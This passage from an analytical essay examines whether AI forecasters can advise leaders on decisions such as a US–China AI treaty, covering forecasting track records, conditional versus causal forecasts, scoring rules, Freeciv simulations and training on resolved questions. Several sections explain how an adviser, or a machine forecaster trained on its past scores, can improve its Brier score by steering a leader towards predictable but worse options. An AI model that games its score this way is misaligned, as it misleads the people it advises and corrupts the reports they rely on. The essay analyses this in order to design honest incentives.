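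This is slightly less damning than it looks, because the economists predicted a growth rate rather than the probability of a recession. Suppose an economist sees a 30% chance that output will fall by 3% and a 70% chance that it will grow by 3.5%. Her average forecast is 1.55% growth, so if a recession followed, the table would count it as missed even if her probabilities were exactly right. Her forecast would be negative only if she put the chance of a recession at about 54% or higher.

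The economists' forecast revisions are better evidence of a fault. As recessions approached, they cut their growth forecasts repeatedly, each time by too little. If a forecaster uses all the information she has, one revision shouldn't predict the direction of the next. Economists were also too slow to recognise booms. In December of a boom year, their growth forecasts for that year were still about 1.5 percentage points too low. An and colleagues take this as some evidence that the economists lacked information, perhaps because their models can't produce large swings away from normal growth. An economist who feared for her reputation would have less reason to keep quiet about a boom than about a recession.

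Recessions happen in about one year in eight, so economists had a reference class, a base rate and decades of practice. Their forecasts were good on average because most years are ordinary, but they gave almost no early warning of recessions, which governments most needed to prepare for.

### Forecasts of AI progress since 2022

According to Astral Codex Ten, leading human and machine forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. It cites the question about the Millennium Problems, to which they gave a 5% probability in the summer of 2026.

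On 8 September, mathematicians at OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents under their direction had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. They had also checked the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). The problem is one of seven that the Clay Mathematics Institute set in 2000 and offers prizes for solving. Three days after the announcement, the institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem as having "apparently been settled".

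On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He had developed it with the company's model Claude. A day later, two organisations that support the proof assistant Lean certified the proof after independent checks, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

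So by any ordinary reading, an event with a 5% chance happened twice. How the question officially resolves depends on its terms. If they require the prize, the answer for 2026 will be No, because the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) defends an "unhurried" evaluation. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute's president told the BBC the prize rules date from before AI. A strict judge might say that Alpöge solved the problem with AI's help, since by his own account he chose the approach before Claude overtook him.

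The 5% forecast had a reasonable basis. Before September, mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in 26 years. That is a base rate of about 4% a year, or 2% for half a year, so the forecast was already more than double what the usual method gives. A panel of experts had also expected a slower pace. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert saw a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Problem by 2040. That is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year over 15 years.

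The same panel forecast the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming tasks. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 33% expected for 2030 after the survey closed, so the 2026 question will resolve at 33% or more.

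Forecasters underestimated AI progress on all four AI questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, though not always badly. One question concerned the mathematics olympiad, and the other three concerned tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that experts gave the actual results on these three tests probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%.

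Forecasters have also overestimated AI progress. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Futures Project, which published the fast-progress scenario *AI 2027*, reviews how its staff did in a 413-person survey of forecasts about AI in 2025. One staff member expected too much progress on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, and two expected too much on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering. Progress on Cybench, a hacking test, was faster than the survey's combined forecast, but public interest in AI grew more slowly than forecast. The AI Futures Project also says that *AI 2027* overestimated how much AI tools were speeding up work in early 2025.

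### One shared error or a faulty method?

Some experts told Alexander that there is no problem to explain. Events with a 5% chance sometimes happen, and because AI capabilities tend to advance together, one surprise can make many forecasts wrong. Ten AI questions with a correlation of 0.5 carry only about as much information as 1.8 independent questions. On this view, forecasters made one large mistake about the years from 2022 to 2026, and their errors should be more balanced in future.

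That could explain all four misses in the 2022 tournament, since participants made those forecasts at about the same time. It explains the later misses less convincingly. The expert panel and the forecasters of summer 2026 could see that AI had beaten earlier expectations, but their forecasts were still too low. As with the economists' revisions, repeated errors in the same direction suggest that forecasters are learning too little from each one.

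But three rounds of forecasts are not many. If each round were equally likely to be too high or too low, all three would be too low one time in eight. People looking for failed forecasts also tend to pick the most striking ones, so the well-known misses probably exaggerate the pattern.

The other explanation is that the usual forecasting method, which relies on how often something has happened before, doesn't suit AI. AI progress may depend more on trends and their causes, such as the scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves with more computing power and data. A forecaster who took such trends seriously could have argued that progress in mathematics since the 2025 olympiad made the record of the previous 26 years largely irrelevant.

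The survey about 2025 gives this explanation some support. Three AI Futures Project employees, whose approach relies heavily on trends, finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, even though their forecasts for some benchmarks were too high. But these were only the staff who agreed to be named, and they would also have ranked near the top if 2025 had just happened to suit their views.

The second explanation fits the timing of the errors better, though the evidence is thin. Even if the first is correct, a leader whose questions are all about AI has little reason to be reassured. A shared error about AI can average out across a tournament that also covers elections, wars and interest rates, but not across her questions.

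Raising every AI forecast by the same amount would not solve the problem either. Alexander asked researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute what happens when someone tells a machine forecaster to assume that AI will advance quickly. They said it raises its estimates on all AI questions without really working out what the assumption implies. That might improve its calibration if forecasts have generally been too low. But it would not help distinguish more likely AI developments from less likely ones, and it would worsen forecasts that are already too high, as some were for 2025.

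### Why climate projections worked

Climate science shows that people can forecast conditions outside past experience, even decades ahead. Climate models projected that global temperatures would rise above any that thermometers had recorded, even though temperatures had hardly changed between the 1940s and 1970. Extending that recent trend would have suggested little or no warming.

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) compared 17 projections, the earliest from 1970, with the warming that followed. For ten of them, the difference between projected and observed warming was within the margin of error. Four projected too much warming and three too little.

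A projection can fail because the model's physics is wrong or because people emit more or less than the modeller assumed. To separate the two, the researchers compared the amount of warming with the change in forcing. Forcing is the effect of greenhouse gases and other influences on the balance between the energy the Earth absorbs and the energy it loses, in watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.7 watts, so the warming that a model implies for a doubling is

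3.7 × (change in temperature)/(change in forcing)

Suppose a model projected 0.9°C of warming from a 1.5-watt rise in forcing, but forcing rose by only 1 watt and the world warmed by 0.6°C. The projection was 50% too high. But the ratio of warming to forcing was the same in both cases, equivalent to about 2.2°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide, so the error came from the assumption about emissions rather than the physics. Judged by this ratio, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

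The models' success is real, but these numbers make it look clearer than it is. The 17 projections aren't independent tests, because several came from the same models with different emissions. The researchers measured the models' skill against a rule that predicts no change, which is easy to beat once the world is warming steadily. Some of the 1970s models were also right partly by luck. They ignored the time the oceans take to absorb heat, which made the projected warming too large, and they left out all influences except carbon dioxide, which made it too small. These offsetting errors qualify the conclusion on RealClimate (2019), a climate-science blog, that models are getting things right "for mostly the right reasons".

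Even so, most of the models agreed with observations after the correction for emissions, including some that had missed the actual temperature. That is hard to explain by luck alone. The models had a better basis than past temperatures, because laboratory measurements had shown how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, independently of the climate record. Carbon dioxide absorbs heat in the same way at concentrations higher than any in human history.

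### Could AI strategy resemble climate science?

A forecaster could treat AI strategy in the same way if she had a tested mechanism linking things she can measure, such as computing power, to the outcomes leaders care about, and if it kept working beyond the range in which researchers had tested it. Scaling laws come closest, but researchers found them by fitting curves to results, so they have less reason than physicists to expect the relationship to continue. The best-established curves also describe how well a model predicts text, while a leader wants to know whether AI could replace her scientists or help someone build a weapon. No equally well-tested rule links text prediction to those abilities.

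She would also need to separate human decisions from the mechanism. Hausfather and colleagues argue that climate modellers can't be expected to predict emissions, which depend on behaviour, technology and economic growth. The modellers instead projected warming for several possible levels of emissions. A similar approach might work for AI capabilities, with one projection for each level of investment. It can't work for the probability of a treaty, because she is trying to forecast the two governments' decisions themselves. Global temperature is also an average, so local variations largely cancel out, whereas a treaty could depend on a quick decision by two presidents.

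Parts of the treaty question do rest on tested mechanisms. Engineers can measure how much electricity a large data centre uses and how much heat it gives off, and work out from this how hard it would be to hide one. They can do this even though there is no precedent for a country letting foreign inspectors into its data centres to enforce limits on AI. The leader could use their answer to judge whether a treaty would be enforceable, but not whether Beijing would sign it.

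## Why is advice harder to score than a prediction?

Someone who forecasts whether Beijing will sign an AI treaty makes one prediction, which later events can confirm or refute. An adviser has to make at least two predictions, one about what will happen if the leader pursues the treaty and one about what will happen if she doesn't. She can do only one, so nobody learns whether the adviser was right about the other. This would be a problem even if AI treaties were common and their effects appeared within a week.

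### How an accurate forecast can make a good treaty look harmful

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if another event is observed. A causal forecast gives the probability of the outcome if somebody takes an action, with the circumstances before the action held fixed. Leaders need causal forecasts, and a conditional forecast can make an action look helpful when it is harmful, or harmful when it is helpful.

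Suppose there is a 20% chance of widespread alarm about AI in the next few years, perhaps after an accident. Governments are much more likely to sign a treaty if there is alarm. Alarm is also a sign that AI is more dangerous, but the treaty cuts the risk of a catastrophe by 40% with or without alarm.

| Situation | Chance of the situation | Chance of a treaty | Risk with a treaty | Risk without |
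|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 20% | 50% | 12% | 20% |
| Calm | 80% | 2.5% | 3% | 5% |

The overall chance of a treaty is 12%, made up of 10% with alarm and 2% without. Five in six treaties therefore come at a time of alarm, and the risk given a treaty is

5/6 × 12% + 1/6 × 3% = 10.5%

Of the 88% of cases without a treaty, only 10 percentage points involve alarm, so the risk given no treaty is

10/88 × 20% + 78/88 × 5% = 6.7%

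Both conditional forecasts are exactly right, but a leader who compared them would conclude that the treaty makes a catastrophe more likely. A causal forecast keeps the chance of alarm at 20% whatever she does:

With a treaty: 0.2 × 12% + 0.8 × 3% = 4.8%

Without: 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5% = 8%

Scoring makes matters worse because the forecast that would mislead the person being advised scores better. Catastrophes follow 10.5% of treaties, so an adviser who gave the causal answer of 4.8% would have a slightly worse expected Brier score than one who said 10.5%.

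In FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, an employee describes asking Claude Opus 5 about a US law to pause the training of the most advanced AI models before the end of 2026. The model gave a 62% chance of an AI event causing more than $1 billion in damage if the law passed, and 8% if it didn't. It put the chance of the law passing at 1.5%. Its explanation was that Congress would act only after a shock, which could also cause the damage. The employee thinks the answer was good but the question was badly chosen.

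Two similar conditional forecasts can mislead a leader as well. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, part of the company's documentation, states that if they are nearly identical, the condition doesn't bear on the outcome. But if calm governments signed treaties 16% of the time instead of 2.5%, the risk in the example would be 6.9% with a treaty and 6.9% without. The treaty would still cut the risk by 40% in both situations. (The same page directs users to a separate tool if the condition is their own choice.)

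### Getting from conditional to causal forecasts

Forecasters can correct for alarm if they know it matters. They forecast the risk with and without a treaty in each situation, then weight the answers by 20% and 80%, as in the causal calculation above. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that machines could do this for many background factors at once. Ten yes/no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human team but manageable for a machine. At least one company already tries something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works.

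The method fails if the list omits something that affects both the treaty and the risk, and it can also fail if the list includes something the treaty changes. For example, if a treaty works by reducing the number of chips available for training AI, comparing only cases with equal numbers of chips would hide its benefit. Most of the combinations will never occur, so nobody can check most of the forecasts.

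A leader who decides this month has an easier task, because she already knows whether there is alarm. If there is, she can compare 12% with 20%. FutureSearch uses this idea in what it calls decision forecasts. It asks for four conditions: one particular person is deciding, she supplies the background information, she will decide soon, and she can't easily undo the decision. It then instructs the forecaster to imagine being in the room with her and to forecast the outcome under each option separately.

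A grant to a charity usually meets all four conditions, but an AI treaty meets hardly any, since two governments have to agree, negotiations can take years and either side can withdraw. FutureSearch acknowledges that it has not solved the problem in the AI law example. To support the method, it cites its forecaster's record on ordinary questions and its own impression of the system's reasoning. Neither tests whether the causal forecasts are right, and relying on the record assumes that accuracy on ordinary questions carries over to causal ones, which is in doubt.

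### Scoring only the option the leader chose

Suppose option A has a 50% chance of success and option B has a 5% chance. If an adviser reports both figures honestly, the leader chooses A, and his expected Brier score is 0.25. If he reports A at 4% instead, she chooses B. His forecast for B is correct and close to certain, so his expected score improves to 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475. Nobody tries A, so his false forecast is never scored, but the leader's chance of success falls by 45 percentage points.

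The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, but that guarantees a reward for honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect which forecasts are scored. Here the adviser can improve his score by steering the person he advises towards a predictable failure.

Honest mistakes can stay hidden in the same way. If an adviser sincerely believes that A has a 4% chance, the leader will also choose B, and the adviser's record will look just as good. She is more likely to try an option he overrates and discover the mistake, but she will probably never discover that he underrated an option, because she is less likely to try it.

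This matters even if a machine forecaster doesn't intend to deceive. If its developers train it on the scores of its past advice, the training will reinforce whatever improved those scores, including pessimism about options that are hard to predict. Current benchmarks mostly avoid this problem because their forecasts don't affect which events take place. A forecast about Nepal's elections, for example, doesn't affect which election is held. A good score on such a benchmark is therefore little evidence of how a system would behave if its forecasts guided decisions.

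In the decision markets that the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999, traders forecast the result of every option, the leader uses the final forecasts to choose, and the organisers cancel the bets on the options she rejects. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how a trader in such a market can profit from misleading the leader.

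In their example, a company will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever is more likely to make a profit. The market's forecast is a two-thirds chance of profit for solar and two-fifths for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a one-third chance. She earns money only if she improves on the previous forecast for the option the company chooses. If she lowers the solar forecast to one-third and leaves wind alone, the company chooses wind and she earns nothing. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and she expects to profit from her solar forecast. The company then makes the investment she believes is worse.

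A better payment formula alone can't solve the problem. According to Chen and colleagues, Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if the forecasts fully determine the leader's choice, no scoring rule can make honesty about every option the adviser's single best strategy. The adviser has no reason to be accurate about an option the leader is certain not to try.

### Why random choice restores honesty

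Chen and colleagues prove that an adviser does have a reason to be honest about every option if two things hold. The leader must give each option some chance of being her choice, and she must divide the adviser's score by that chance. His expected total is then

Σ (chance of choosing the option) × (expected squared error)/(chance of choosing the option)

The two chances cancel, leaving the sum of his expected squared errors on all the options. He can't change which errors count, so he does best by reporting each probability truthfully.

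Suppose the leader takes the option with the higher forecast 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time, and the penalty for each forecast is divided by the chance that its option was taken. An honest adviser then expects a total penalty of 0.25 + 0.0475, or about 0.30. One who reports A at 4% expects 0.46 for A and 0.0475 for B, or about 0.51, so lying no longer helps. Without the division, lying would help, because the liar would expect a penalty of about 0.05 and the honest adviser 0.25.

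Chen and colleagues compare the leader to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students will prepare for every question if she might mark any of them and gives more weight to the ones she rarely marks.

Random choice also removes the difference between conditional and causal forecasts. If treaties were chosen by lottery, they would be no more likely in times of alarm than in times of calm, so comparing cases with and without a treaty would show the treaty's effect. Medical researchers assign patients to treatments at random for the same reason.

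The average harm from using a lottery can be small. The leader can set the best option's chance as close to 100% as she likes, and in the treaty example, a 1% chance of making the wrong choice adds only 0.03 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. But she has to obey the lottery even when it picks a bad option. If the adviser expects her to overrule it in those cases, he has no incentive to be honest. A president could hardly defend to voters a decision to give up a treaty she believed in because of a one-in-a-hundred draw, and some options, such as starting a war, are too dangerous to include in the lottery.

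She also wouldn't learn much from a single decision. There is a 99% chance that the forecast for the less favoured option gets no score and a 1% chance that its squared error is multiplied by 100. On average, she would have to make a hundred such decisions to test the less favoured option once. An online shop can do that in a minute when it chooses which page to show customers, but a head of government can't do it with treaties.

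### Rewarding the adviser in other ways

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes making advisers compete. Each adviser's reward depends on how much better he scores than his rival, so one adviser's gain is the other's loss. Suppose both advisers know the true probabilities for A and B. If both report them honestly, neither expects to outscore the other whichever option the leader chooses, so neither gains from steering her to B.

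If one adviser falsely reports A at 4%, she can use the more optimistic forecast for each option and choose A. The liar then expects to lose by 0.21. This rule lets her always choose the option she prefers, without a lottery, but it works here because both advisers know the same facts. Two machine forecasters built on similar language models might both sincerely put A at 4%, and competition between them wouldn't expose the mistake.

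The leader could also ask only for a recommendation. Chen and colleagues show that an adviser can have an incentive to name her preferred option, without any random choice, if she wants to maximise an expected value. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer ask which payments encourage an adviser to be honest both in recommending an action and in predicting its results.

One way is to give the adviser a stake in the outcome. Suppose he receives 1 point if the recommended option succeeds, minus his squared error. If the true probability of success is q and he reports it honestly, he expects

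q − q(1 − q) = q²

Recommending A gives him an average score of 0.25, compared with 0.0025 for B. He now has a reason to recommend the better option and to report its probability accurately. The Brier score alone gave him a reason to recommend the worse option, because it rewarded only predictability.

However, the leader gets no reliable estimate for the options the adviser rejects, so she can't tell whether the choice was close. She also has to define success and wait to see whether it happens. For a treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe over several decades, the adviser's bonus would arrive too late to influence anyone.

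### Forecasts that change what happens

Machine-learning researchers use the term "performative prediction" for a forecast that influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a rumour that a bank will fail can cause withdrawals that ruin the bank, and a warning about an epidemic can lead people to take precautions that stop it.

Suppose two governments will push hard for an AI treaty only if their advisers give it at least a 10% chance. If they push, the chance of a treaty is 20%, and otherwise it is 1%. The advisers will be right whether they say 1% or 20%. The expected Brier scores are 0.0099 and 0.16 respectively, and lower is better, so the forecast that makes the treaty unlikely scores better. Both forecasts would be well calibrated over many such cases, so calibration can't separate them.

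The two forecasters that gave a similar treaty a 1% and a 2.2% chance could make it less likely if campaigners and officials took those figures as a reason to stop trying. The danger is greater if many people consult the same few systems, because officials in Washington and Beijing could then both give up after reading similar numbers.

Other forecasts are self-defeating. Suppose an outbreak has a 10% chance of becoming a pandemic if a government does nothing and a 1% chance if it acts, and the government acts only if its adviser forecasts at least 5%. Any forecast of 5% or more leads the government to act, which makes the true probability 1%. Any lower forecast leads it to do nothing, which makes the true probability 10%, so no forecast can be correct.

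He can avoid this by giving both figures, one for each choice the government could make. But if the government acts on the warning, nobody can check the 10% that persuaded it. An official who prevents a disaster may then appear to have wasted money.

Giving a separate forecast for each option accounts for the leader's own reaction, but not for everyone else's. FutureSearch instructs its system to consider how other people will respond to a decision, but AI systems may be weak at this. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, expert human forecasters found that leading AI systems' main strategic failures were in assessing the incentives of political and business leaders and judging whether those leaders would carry out their stated plans. Forecasting how Beijing would respond to an American proposal requires both judgments.

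### Which questions and which options?

Tournament organisers give forecasters the questions, but a leader's adviser has to work out what to ask. Good Judgment points out that no benchmark measures this work. In the company's trials, AI systems wrote questions that relied on nonexistent data, had ambiguous criteria or missed the political context. The company doesn't report how often these faults occurred.

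Telling the Future also argues that a single probability is of little use to decision-makers, who need to know why an outcome is likely, what would make it more or less likely, and how a wide range of alternatives compare. The author thinks inexpensive machine forecasts could help with this.

Some questions are also far more informative than others. Suppose the answer to a short-range question will be Yes with probability q, and that a forecaster would put the risk of an AI catastrophe at p₁ after a Yes and p₀ after a No. One measure of the question's value is the expected squared change in her forecast:

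q(1 − q)(p₁ − p₀)²

Suppose a leader puts a risk at 4%, and a question's value is the average squared change its answer would make to her estimate. If Yes and No are equally likely and would move her estimate to 6% and 2%, the question's value is 0.0004. If the equally likely answers to a second question would move it to 4.1% and 3.9%, that question's value is 400 times smaller. A machine could answer the second question perfectly, and the leader would still learn almost nothing about the risk.

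Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find questions that would be more informative about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. It interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then made conditional forecasts, which the institute used to measure how informative the questions were. Among questions that resolve in 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms (p = 0.025).

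This suggests that popular questions are a poor guide to what matters, although eight forecasters is a small sample. The measure also depends on the forecasters' own conditional forecasts, so it shows which events would change their minds. Those may be the wrong events if the forecasters misunderstand the causes of the risk.

Overlooking an option can do more harm than misjudging probabilities. Suppose an adviser gives option A a 40% chance of success and option B 10%, when the true figures are 50% and 5%. The leader still chooses A, so the errors do no harm. But if neither of them thinks of option C, which has an 80% chance, her chance of success is 30 percentage points lower than it could have been. In the treaty case, C might be a narrower agreement to report AI accidents, or an offer to inspect one data centre on each side. Scoring the adviser's accuracy on A and B would not reveal the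 omission.

### Can machines answer conditional questions?

There is little direct evidence. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute found around late 2025 that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and seemed not to fully understand them. The post gives no figures or examples, so it is unclear how large the gap was or how much of it remains.

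The institute's researchers expected gradual improvement rather than a sudden jump. They would not guess whether current systems are better than an average intelligent person at conditional forecasts, but they thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters. The institute is working on a new benchmark that should give a better measure.

Another experiment, from mid-2025, provides related but weaker evidence. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* compared how different instructions affected forecasting accuracy. A superforecaster's "Conditional Odds-Ratio" prompt was the only one that made forecasts significantly less accurate after statistical adjustment. The experiment measured how well the models forecast when they followed the instructions but did not test their answers to conditional questions.

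### Replaying a game with one change

To score causal forecasts, researchers need a world where they can try more than one option. The Forecasting Research Institute uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations found cities, develop technology and fight wars. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) has computer players run a game to turn 60, then gives the forecaster a report on it (about 300 lines of text and six maps in the paper's example). The forecaster answers questions about turns 90 to 270, such as whether a civilisation will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The researchers continue the game to get the answers.

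For causal questions, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing and play on from the copy. In one test they switched a civilisation's government to a republic, and in another they added 500 gold to its treasury. Nine language models made forecasts with and without information about the change, and the researchers compared both sets with the outcome of the changed game. The information improved every model's forecasts on average, by between 0.029 and 0.057 for the republic and between 0.013 and 0.062 for the gold.

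A better score doesn't prove that a model understood the effects of the change. Suppose an event has a 50% chance in the changed game and the model originally gave it 90%. If news of the change merely makes the model less confident and it lowers its forecast to 80%, its expected Brier score still improves from 0.41 to 0.34.

In a control experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.169 on ordinary questions and 0.165 when the researchers added a condition that changed nothing (lower is better). When the condition was the switch to a republic, it scored 0.360, much worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%. The control result suggests that the word "if" did not cause the poor score. A model can forecast the consequences of a change very badly even when being told about the change helps it.

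The models also struggled with ordinary questions. Their average Brier score was 0.205 at turn 90 and 0.264 at turn 270, even though they could read the reports almost perfectly in separate tests. In a pilot, ten people who tried 24 questions about quantities did no better than a rule that spread probability evenly over the possible ranges. Lee and colleagues therefore treat the pilot as a check that people can do the task, and call the causal experiments demonstrations.

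The researchers have not yet made one comparison that would help the leader. They plan to collect many games in which changes such as a new form of government happen naturally, then ask conditional questions about them. Comparing these with the copied games would show whether a model can distinguish the effects of becoming a republic from other traits that republics share.

They also suggest replaying each game many times with different random events. This would help because a single pair of games can't separate the effect of a change from luck. If a change raises the chance of some event from 40% to 50%, the expected difference reaches two standard errors after about 200 games with the change and 200 without.

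### Do lessons from the game apply elsewhere?

There is some evidence that models that forecast well on ForecastBench also forecast well in the game. Lee and colleagues compared the rankings of 30 models in the game with their rankings on ForecastBench's dataset questions. The correlation was 0.63 for forecasts of turn 90 and 0.43 over all horizons, but only 0.17 for turn 210, which could easily be due to chance. These were ordinary forecasts, so the correlations don't show that a good ForecastBench score predicts skill at causal forecasts.

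The game has also exposed a weakness that appears in real data. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked models to give a range of possible values for quantities such as how much gold a civilisation would have. Models with higher scores on general AI benchmarks gave better ranges at short horizons. At the longest horizon, they gave worse ranges but still did better on yes/no questions. They tended to extend rapid growth too far, so the upper end of their ranges was much too high when growth stopped.

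The researchers found the same pattern in records of COVID-19, measles, house prices and hyperinflation, but not in those of influenza. In most of these tests, the models saw unlabelled numbers and had little opportunity to reason. Telling them the country and start date reversed the pattern for COVID-19, but explaining the context didn't help with hyperinflation. A model may therefore score well on yes/no questions but still forecast amounts poorly.

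Astral Codex Ten argues that the gap between ordinary and causal questions may be similar in a game and in the real world, even though the real world is harder to forecast. That is plausible if models confuse causes with correlations, because the same confusion would affect their answers about treaties. It is less plausible if models don't know how governments behave, because a model could know Freeciv's rules well without understanding Chinese politics.

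The game also leaves out much of what makes advice difficult. The researchers choose the options, so the game doesn't test whether a model can think of a better one. The computer players follow fixed rules, and Lee and colleagues warn that skill at forecasting them may not carry over to opponents who adapt as people do. Those players also can't read a forecast and change their plans in response, as Beijing could.

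## Does training on resolved questions teach skill that carries over?

A person has to wait months to find out whether a forecast was right, but a developer can train a language model on tens of thousands of questions whose answers are already known and score each attempt within seconds. Several studies show that this training improves forecasts on new questions of the same kind. The leader's questions are of a different kind, so the benefit to her depends on whether the model has learned to estimate probabilities in general or only to do well on questions that somebody will score.

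### Turning news into training questions

A language model's knowledge stops at a certain date, so it can only predict later events, even when its developer already knows the outcomes. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used this gap to train a system called OpenForecaster.

They collected about 248,000 news articles and had a language model write up to three questions about each, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. A second model discarded unclear questions and rewrote those that gave away the answer. About 52,000 questions remained, 7% of the original number. Training on the uncleaned questions made the forecasts worse.

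The trained model, Qwen3-8B, is small, with 8 billion adjustable parameters. For each question, it receives up to five extracts from news published at least a month before the answer was known. It reasons in writing and gives one answer, with a probability q that the answer is right. It makes eight attempts at each question, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make attempts with above-average scores more likely. This is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward good results without showing the model how to reach them.

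The reward includes a version of the Brier score in which higher is better:

Correct answer: 1 − (1 − q)²

Wrong answer: −q²

If the answer has a true chance p of being right, the expected score is p² − (q − p)², so the model does best by reporting q = p. But the model gains little by guessing on hard questions, since a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores at most 0.0025 on average and "Unknown" scores 0. A model trained on this score alone answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Chandak and colleagues therefore added one point for every correct answer. This raises the most that the 5% guess can score on average to 0.0525 without changing the best choice of q, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers.

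### What the training improved

The researchers tested OpenForecaster on 302 questions from May to August 2025, taken from news outlets they had not used in training. It had a better Brier-type score than GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model 15 times its size, although some larger models named the right answer more often. On 86 questions from FutureX, an outside forecasting benchmark, it was the most accurate model they tried.

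Training also improved the model's calibration on three tests of factual knowledge and reasoning that involve no forecasting. This is evidence of transfer, since the model seems to have learned something general about how much to trust its own answers.

A smaller experiment was less encouraging. The researchers trained one copy of the model on 20,000 yes/no questions and another on 20,000 questions that required a name or other short answer. On short-answer questions, the Brier-type score rose from −0.009 to 0.086 after short-answer training, but only to 0.004 after yes/no training. Short-answer training did not improve forecasts on yes/no questions from Metaculus. Only short-answer questions require the model to think of the candidates itself, and a larger model might transfer better between the two formats. Still, such weak transfer between answer formats is a reason not to assume that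 skill at forecasting months ahead carries over to forecasting decades ahead.

The only long-range test was indirect. It used questions with deadlines up to 2028 and measured whether the model's probabilities were consistent with one another, for example whether its forecasts for an event and its opposite added up to 100%. Even perfectly consistent forecasts can be inaccurate. The paper's main text reports improvements of 44% and 19% on two measures of consistency, but its detailed results show 15% and 4%. The model's forecasts for an event and its opposite became less consistent after training.

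Chandak and colleagues left out long-form forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them. A leader deciding on a treaty needs a long-form forecast that explains how Beijing might respond and what could change its mind.

In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on records of forecasting research about questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The trained model forecast later events more accurately than the original model did. Every test event opened and closed within the same three months, so the study showed that the gain carried over to a later period but did not test longer horizons.

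### Stock forecasts from one day to six months

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) report results by horizon in *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* They trained two models, with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters, on 3,807 cases from 2011 to 2023. In each case, the model could look up prices and news from before a given date, and then predicted how much a large American company's share price would change over the next 1 to 126 trading days.

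A forecast scores 0 if it gets the direction wrong and up to 100 if it gets the direction right, depending on how close it is to the actual change. For example, predicting a 3% rise scores about 75 if the actual rise is 5%. On test cases from May 2025 to June 2026, training raised the smaller model's average score from 24.0 to 47.0 and the larger model's from 27.4 to 54.7. The table compares them with GLM-5.3, a larger general-purpose model not trained on this task.

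| Model | Short: 1–10 trading days | Long: 21–126 trading days |
|---|---|---|
| Trained 8B | 49.3 | 43.7 |
| Trained 30B | 56.4 | 52.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 48.9 | 57.4 |

The two trained models did worse at longer horizons, while GLM-5.3 did better and overtook them. That would make sense if specialised training helps mainly at short horizons and general ability matters more at longer ones. But 126 trading days is only about six months, and both trained models had practised at every horizon in the test, so the results can't show how they would do at horizons they hadn't trained on.

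GLM-5.3's lead may not reflect skill either. Its developer released it in August 2026, after the last forecast date, so its training data may have included some of the prices it was asked to predict. It averaged 52.4 over the whole test but only 28.1 on the most recent cases, where memory would have helped least. A simple rule that extends recent price trends scored 42.5 on those cases. The study also doesn't report the 8B and 30B models' scores at each horizon before training, so readers can't tell at which horizons training helped most.

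Guo and colleagues also chose test cases in which the evidence available at the time pointed towards what later happened. When they included all 412 candidate cases from the final period, the larger model's score fell from 54.2 to 35.2. The smaller model's score fell to 25.9, below the simple rule's 28.3. Nobody can select a leader's questions this way, because doing so requires knowing the outcome.

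The skill could also carry over only to a limited extent, because the models mostly learned to estimate the size of share price changes, which does not help with questions about a treaty. Better size estimates accounted for about 80% of the improvement, and the rest came from getting the direction right more often. Before training, the smaller model typically predicted changes about a seventh as large as the real ones. Enlarging those forecasts closed less than half of the gap to the trained model, so training taught it more than a single correction factor.

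### Three policies behind one score

Suppose a machine forecaster has an excellent Brier score on 1,000 resolved questions, and a leader asks it whether the United States and China will sign an AI treaty by 2050. In machine learning, a policy is the rule that determines what a system does in each situation. At least three policies could have produced that score, and they could give her different answers.

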